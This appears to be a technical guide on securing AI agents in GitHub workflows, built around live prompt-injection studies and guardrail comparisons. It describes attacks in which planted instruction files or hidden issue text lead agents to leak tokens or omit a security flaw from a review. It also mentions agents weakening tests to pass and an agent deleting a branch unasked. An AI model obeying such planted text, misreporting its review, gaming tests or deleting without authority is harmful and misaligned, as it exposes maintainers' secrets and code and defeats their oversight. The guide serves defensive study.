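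The harness check and ActPlane missed mostly different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, though the study didn't run them together. This supports the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers more strongly than the kernel's theoretical 13 routes do.

"Checked" means only that an action passed through a point where a control could evaluate it. The control may still have allowed something harmful or applied a badly written rule. ActPlane's single denial shows that it can block an action, but is almost no evidence of how often it decides correctly. The figures in *guardscope* therefore can't substitute for a false-negative rate.

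### Controls that are present but not consulted

A control can also fail to evaluate actions on routes it is supposed to cover. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested a system that applies one policy in four places: inside the agent's process, at a tool gateway, at a network proxy, and at a hook that a coding agent calls before it uses a tool. All four query the same decision service.

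The other three always got the same decision as the in-process check on the test cases they could forward, across 1,865 comparisons. But the tool gateway could forward only 345 of the 1,540 cases, and the coding-agent hook only 347. Most of these gaps came from how Shaw configured the test, and a real deployment can have the same problem. If the gateway isn't set up to report a call's destination, a rule that limits destinations doesn't apply, and the service allows the call.

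In five further cases, all with unusual argument values, the coding-agent hook never contacted the service. The system can be set to block an action when it has no decision ("fail closed"), but by default it lets the action continue ("fail open"). It therefore neither stopped these calls nor recorded a decision, though the coding agent's own permissions might still have blocked them. Shaw, who built the system, found the fault only by generating more than a thousand extra cases.

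Claims of full coverage deserve suspicion. *Governed MCP* (2026), a kernel-level design for governing tools, first reported that checks covered all 123 paths from agent to system. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through a check, and the earlier claim was withdrawn.

Sometimes actions go unchecked because a rules file is missing. According to Microsoft, its toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules, though its dashboard may still show the agent as governed. Toyoda and colleagues guarded against this by starting each run with an action that the policy had to deny, and continuing only once the control had refused and logged it. Maintainers can do the same after every change to a workflow.

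### The example repository

A tool gateway alone would cover nearly everything the labelling agent does if the agent has no shell and reads issues and proposes labels through the gateway's tools. One route out of 15 may therefore be enough for that agent.

The reviewing agent is different because it also runs the tests. The gateway would receive the agent's requests to fetch a pull request or post a comment, but not its shell commands, its edits to files on the runner, or any connections the tests open. If the agent posted its comment with a shell command instead of the tool, that would bypass the gateway too. A harness check would also cover the shell commands, but not what the tests do after they start.

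A read-only token still works in all these cases, because GitHub checks the token's permissions when a request arrives. GitHub refuses a write whether the request came from a tool, a script or a process left running in the background. This protection fails if the agent can reach another credential with broader permissions, as the agent at PocketOS did.

Network limits also work without a decision about each action. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked direct connections, both of the test's attempts failed, although neither had reached the gateway. But the limit has to cover everything the agent can start. According to GitHub, the firewall for its Copilot agent covers processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not tool servers or the workflow's setup steps.

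Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a similar boundary. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not file tools, local tool servers or hooks. It is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it. Anthropic calls the shell sandbox alone "not sufficient for fully unattended runs", and most pipelines run fully unattended. Maintainers can close this gap by running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine, so the same outer limits apply to every tool.

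## Which threats does each guardrail stop, and at what cost?

This table compares five kinds of guardrail against the nine threats to a pipeline agent. "Fixed rules" includes permissions, allowlists, sandboxes and limits on who can start the agent. "Human approval" can come before a run starts or before a change takes effect.

| Threat | Content filter | Fixed rules | Staged writes | Action classifier | Human approval |
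|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for harmful content | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces |
| 2. Prompt injection | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| 3. Outsider's file loaded as instructions | Does nothing | Prevents | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| 4. Leaked secrets or private code | Reduces | Prevents | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| 5. Deletion or change nobody asked for | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
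| 6. Reviewer talked into missing a flaw | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Reduces |
| 7. Malicious dependency, plugin or tool | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| 8. Insecure code | Reduces | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Reduces |
| 9. Inflated model bill | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents |

"Prevents" means the guardrail rules out the harm if the maintainers configure it correctly. "Reduces" means it makes the harm rarer or less serious. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

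Fixed rules can prevent leaks because an agent can't publish a secret it doesn't have or private code it can't read. They can also keep an outsider's instruction file from reaching the harness by giving the agent only the main branch's copies of such files. But they only reduce unrequested changes, since an agent allowed to close ten spam issues can close ten real bug reports instead.

Content filters on issues and comments don't check instruction files, because the harness reads those files directly from the runner's disk. The filters don't keep the model bill down either, and one that runs on a language model adds a charge for every junk issue it reads.

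Staged writes help even when someone asks the agent for malware, because an agent that can only propose labels has nowhere to publish it. They don't help when an attacker misleads a reviewer, because a false comment looks like any other comment. They also don't make code more secure, since they only pass it on for something else to check.

Action classifiers also miss insecure code. Auto mode, for example, doesn't check edits to the project itself. Action classifiers can block untrusted code but may let through a tampered package that the project already uses.

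A fixed rule that blocks any change that fails its tests or a vulnerability scan from being merged can reduce insecure code. OWASP warns that agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting or weakening them, so the pipeline should also flag removed tests.

Human approval prevents an inflated bill only if it comes before the run, when the agent hasn't yet called the model. The other ratings in that column are lower because people miss things. The testers in Anthropic's trial missed most of the dangerous commands.

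### Live attacks on real workflows

The best evidence of how much these guardrails help in a pipeline comes from GitInject, a framework that runs attacks on real GitHub workflows instead of simulating an agent's tools. For each run, Isbarov and colleagues created a new public repository, installed a workflow, and submitted an issue, comment or pull request containing the attack. GitHub ran the workflow as it would for any project, and the framework then checked the outcome and deleted the repository.

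Researchers tested 11 attacks on five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Most of the attacks leave evidence that a script can find, such as a token in a public comment. For attacks meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the review against written criteria, and the researchers checked every verdict. They ran each case five times. Of 23 attack-workflow pairs, 15 succeeded with at least one model.

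Pull requests that add an instruction file (threat 3) were the most effective attack route. The researchers tried two such attacks on nine models, one to steal a credential and one to suppress a finding in a review. Seven models carried out both. Six of the nine refused every comparable attack placed in the text of an issue or pull request.

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, resisted the instruction files. Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed them both times. All three companies have since released newer models, so the exact results are dated. But the Gemini result shows that maintainers can't assume a newer model will resist such files.

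The weakness extends beyond GitHub. When Isbarov and colleagues moved two of the attacks on Claude Code to GitLab and Hugging Face, the instruction-file versions succeeded in all five runs on both platforms. Instructions in a pull request's description also extracted a token every time on Hugging Face, though this attack failed on GitHub and GitLab.

The Claude and Codex review workflows used the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, which normally withholds the model key from a fork's pull request. Their results therefore apply most directly to projects that supply the key another way, or to attackers who can push a branch to the repository itself. The researchers switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target`, which doesn't have this limit.

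### What the countermeasures stopped

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a gap in the tests or checking that a security fix works.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Repository token not stored | 6 | 5 |
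| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction files removed | 3 | 4 |
| These three together | 2 | 4 |
| These three plus an author filter | 0 | 3 |
| Author filter alone | 0 | 4 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The least disruptive defence is a one-line setting for the GitHub action that downloads a repository onto the runner. In the versions tested, the action saved the repository token in the local Git settings by default, where an agent could read it. Turning this off stopped three attacks without causing any tasks to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend doing so for every repository that uses the action, with or without an agent. It didn't protect Gemini's model key, which was stored elsewhere.

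Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four attempts to steal credentials, because each depended on a shell command. It also prevented the agent from completing the one ordinary task that needed a shell.

The researchers removed instruction files by deleting every Markdown file from the downloaded copy, which stopped all but the three attacks that didn't use such a file. This defence is fragile because Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from another file format, and Claude's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test whether attackers could use these. Vendors decide which files their agents trust, so maintainers may have to update their list of file types to remove after every release.

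An author filter refuses to run the agent for anyone outside a trusted list. It stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders, so the test couldn't show what the other defences add. On this test, the filter alone did better than the full combination, with the same protection and one more task completed. The other defences still matter because the filter doesn't stop a malicious instruction file that a maintainer has already merged, or an attacker who has taken over a trusted account.

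Stopping the agent from merging code didn't block any of the attacks, because none of them needed a merge for its immediate aim. It is still worth doing, because it lets a person decide what happens after a bad review.

### Why a false review survives tool limits

Four of the nine attacks were designed to make the agent miss a flaw, and the tool restrictions stopped none of them. In one, a pull request adds code meant to protect a website from forged requests. The code takes slightly longer to compare two secret values when more of their characters match, so an attacker can work out the secret by timing many attempts. The pull request also adds an instruction file telling the agent not to comment on such comparisons because a separate security team reviews them.

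Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the file. Its review described the comparisons as properly handled and raised only minor points. In a run without the file, the model reported the flaw.

A tool restriction can't block this attack, because the attack makes the agent leave a sentence out. The result is still an ordinary review comment on the right pull request, so an action classifier would allow it, and so would the job that applies staged writes. Removing the instruction file stops this version, but the fourth attack put a fake audit notice in the pull request's description, which a reviewer normally has to read. Only that attack and one that ran up the model bill survived the combination of three defences.

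### How far to trust the numbers

With only five runs per case, the measured success rates are very uncertain. Based on 95% confidence intervals, Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. An attack that works 20% of the time would fail all five runs about a third of the time. This matters for a public repository, where an attacker can try again by opening another pull request.

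To test whether the results depended on lucky wording, the researchers had a model write ten new versions of each of two attacks for both instruction files and pull request descriptions. All 20 instruction-file versions succeeded and all 20 pull-request-description versions failed, matching the originals. This makes it less likely that the results depended on lucky wording, but the check covered only Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one workflow.

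The task counts are even rougher. In such a small set, losing one task in five could mean that a defence affects one unusual job or a large part of a project's work.

Live testing avoids a serious problem with simulated tests. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt their pipeline attacks in three existing benchmarks and compared the benchmarks' predictions with the results of 69 live attacks, 14 of which succeeded.

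| Benchmark | Real successes missed (of 14) | Failures wrongly predicted to succeed (of 55) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched real outcomes more often than AgentDojo only because they predicted that every attack would fail. When an agent looked for the stored token, the simulated shell returned nothing, whereas a real runner returned the token. AgentDojo also predicted success for attacks that a real sandbox or firewall would have blocked.

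None of the three benchmarks was designed for pipelines, so this isn't a flaw in them. But it makes the AgentDojo scores for CaMeL and for guards such as StepGuard a poor guide to how those systems would perform on a GitHub runner.

Even a live test can mislead if it uses the wrong account. The researchers found an attack on a workflow that repairs failed builds, and it worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When they tried it from a fork, the workflow never started because GitHub doesn't supply information that the workflow requires, so they dropped the attack from their results.

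### Configuring the example repository

The first improvement is to split the example's single agent into a labelling agent, which strangers need to be able to start, and a reviewing agent, which they don't. This is one reasonable configuration using GitHub Agentic Workflows.

| Setting | Labelling agent | Reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new issue, with a cap on runs | Automatic for members' pull requests; a maintainer starts it for outsiders' |
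| Text it can read | The new issue, unless its author is on the blocked list | Members' text, plus outside pull requests that a maintainer has labelled as approved |
| Credentials | Read-only access to this repository; the model key stays in the proxy | The same |
| Tools | Read the issue; propose labels | Read the pull request, its changes and the main branch; propose a comment |
| Network | Nothing beyond the proxy and tool gateway | The same |
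| Staged writes | Up to two labels from a fixed list, on that issue | One comment on that pull request |
| Content filter | None | A secret scanner, and a model check that uses a different engine from the agent |
| Approval | None | A person approves outside pull requests for review and decides every merge |

The labelling agent departs from GitHub's advice in two ways. Anyone can start it, which GitHub's *Security Best Practices* calls "high risk" in public repositories. It also uses the lowest trust setting, which lets it read text from strangers, although GitHub's guide to public repositories recommends that setting only for workflows that don't change anything on GitHub directly. The risk is acceptable here because the agent's only change is a label from a fixed list, which a maintainer can remove.

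The list must leave out any label that has a special meaning. With integrity filtering, according to GitHub's documentation, an approval label raises the trust level of any item that carries it. If the labelling agent could apply that label, an attacker might use the agent to get hostile text approved for the reviewing agent.

The maintainers could switch off GitHub's model-based threat check for the labelling agent, since a label from a fixed list can't contain a leaked key or an insult. That would save a model call on each issue. They should keep the check for the reviewing agent because it writes free text.

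The reviewing agent works from a copy of the main branch and reads the outsider's changes as text, through the tool gateway. The harness therefore finds only the maintainers' instruction files, and nobody has to keep a list of file types to remove. If a pull request adds a `CLAUDE.md`, the agent sees it as part of the proposed changes, with no more authority than the rest. The agent can still read the surrounding code to work out how a change affects it.

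Under this arrangement, the agent can't run the outsider's code, so the project's tests need a separate job. That job uses the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, so it runs without stored secrets. It should give the agent only a pass or fail, because the test logs can contain text that the outsider wrote. The drawback is that the agent can't investigate why a test failed.

Since June, version 7 of the download action has by default blocked workflows that use `pull_request_target` from fetching a fork's pull request, according to GitHub (2026). This makes a dangerous arrangement harder to set up by accident. The block doesn't cover workflows that start from a comment or scripts that download the code with Git commands, and it leaves the ordinary `pull_request` trigger unchanged. A project that needs to check out a fork's code can override the block.

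The maintainers should compile both workflows in strict mode, which rejects wildcard network rules and direct write permissions for the agent. Neither workflow should share a cache with the release workflow, since a shared cache was the weak point at Cline. OWASP recommends requiring specific reviewers for changes to workflow and instruction files, so that nobody can loosen these settings unnoticed.

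An action classifier would have few actions to check in either workflow, since neither agent has shell access. If the maintainers later let the reviewing agent write fixes and run commands, a classifier inside the sandbox would become useful. That agent would also need its own permissions and a person to approve its changes.

### A hostile issue

Suppose a stranger opens an issue about a crash, with a hidden paragraph that tells the labelling agent to publish its credentials and to mark the stranger's own pull request as approved for the reviewing agent. The labelling agent runs on every new issue, so its model reads the hidden text. The model may well ignore the instructions, but suppose it follows them.

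The attempt to publish credentials fails because the model key is in the proxy, outside the agent's container. If the agent obtained the key despite this isolation, it would still have no tool for posting text and no connection to an outside address. The attacker would need a second failure, such as a hole in the firewall, to get the key out.

The attempt to approve the pull request fails because the approval label isn't on the permitted list. The job that applies labels also takes its target from GitHub's record of the event, so it could only have labelled the stranger's issue. If the maintainers had put the label on the list by mistake and let the agent choose its target, the pull request would count as approved, but a maintainer would still have to start the review. If the attacker also misled the reviewing agent, the result would be one bad comment, and a person would still decide whether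 to merge.

With this configuration, the attacker can still get the wrong label onto their own issue, and a maintainer would have to correct it by hand.

### An overeager deletion

Suppose a member opens a pull request that drops support for an old version of the software. No attacker is involved. While reviewing the change, the agent finds a branch that holds the old version and decides to delete it, although some customers still depend on it.

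The tool list prevents the deletion because it includes no shell and no tool for removing branches. The agent can still suggest the deletion in its comment, but a maintainer who knows about those customers can reject the suggestion.

If the maintainers had added a shell so that the agent could run tests, the agent could try to delete the branch with a Git command. GitHub would refuse because the agent's access is read-only. But if they had also given the job write permission, or left a more powerful token within the agent's reach, the deletion would succeed unless a separate rule protected the branch. Staged writes wouldn't help, because the agent would have bypassed them. Requiring approval for merges wouldn't help either, because deleting a branch doesn't involve a merge. An action classifier might catch it, though the one in auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions at launch.

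After that, the project could only try to recover what was lost. Anyone with a recent copy of the branch could restore it, but a deleted database may have no such copy. So the most important protection here is the lack of write access, which applies no matter which tools the agent has.

### What the guardrails cost

Each guardrail has a different mix of costs.

| Guardrail | Work lost | Delay | Model calls | Upkeep | Contributors refused |
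|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Writes cancelled by false alarms | An extra job | Usually one or more per run | Adjusting prompts and exclusions | Those whose issues it wrongly blocks |
| Fixed rules | Tasks that need a forbidden tool or site | Very little | None | Lists of tools, sites and people | Possibly all outsiders |
| Staged writes | Tasks that need GitHub's response during a run | Extra jobs | None | List of permitted changes | None |
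| Action classifier | Safe actions it wrongly blocks | A pause before some actions | One or two per action judged | Rules and trusted services | None |
| Human approval | Whatever nobody gets round to approving | Until a maintainer is free | None | Maintainers' attention | Those whose work nobody approves |

The clearest loss in the example is that the reviewing agent can't run code. The labelling agent loses very little, because its task never needed a shell or the internet. Protecting an agent with a narrow task generally means giving up less useful work, which is another reason to split the agent in two.

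According to GitHub's *Cost Management*, the cost of an agentic workflow consists of runner time and model charges. GitHub bills runner time by the minute and rounds up for each job, so the extra jobs that make staged writes safe can double the billed time of a short run. For example, a review with four 20-second jobs is billed as four minutes, while a single 80-second job would be billed as two.

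Isbarov and colleagues tested an attack that runs up a project's model bill and found that it added fairly little. They used a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows. The run cost $1.11 if Claude Opus 4.7 complied and wrote a very long answer, and $0.32 if it refused. They project that 100 such pull requests would cost the attacker nothing and the project between $32 and $111 in model charges, and would use 400 minutes of runner time.

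A tighter spending cap limits this further. GitHub suggests using the cost of the most expensive recent run as a cautious cap. If the most expensive recent labelling run cost 10 cents (an invented figure), that cap would limit model charges for 100 junk issues to $10, compared with $1,000 at the default of $10 per run. But an unusually long, genuine bug report might reach the cap and get no label.

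Content filters can also delay large changes. GitHub warns that big patches can make its threat check time out, which cancels the writes. Its suggested remedies include allowing more time, splitting the change, and shortening the text before the check. Shortening the text is risky because an attacker could put the harmful part where the filter no longer reads it.

Upkeep is harder to estimate, partly because security settings can conflict. Strict mode guards against tampering by requiring maintainers to pin every action to an exact version. But when GitHub added its safer download behaviour to older versions, only workflows that followed a major version received it automatically. Projects that pinned exact versions had to upgrade manually.

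Filters that look for hostile wording also need continual adjustment. GitHub Next calls this "a cat-and-mouse game", in which attackers keep rephrasing and maintainers must decide how many false alarms to tolerate. Rules about who wrote a text don't need this adjustment, but they shift the burden to contributors.

An author filter on both agents would be the easiest protection to maintain, and it stopped every attack in Isbarov and colleagues' test. But it would also deny automatic labels and reviews to newcomers, whom a public project wants to attract. In the configuration above, newcomers get labels immediately but wait for a maintainer before getting a review. If a flood of junk issues uses up the cap on runs, newcomers lose the labels too, and maintainers have to label the genuine reports by hand.
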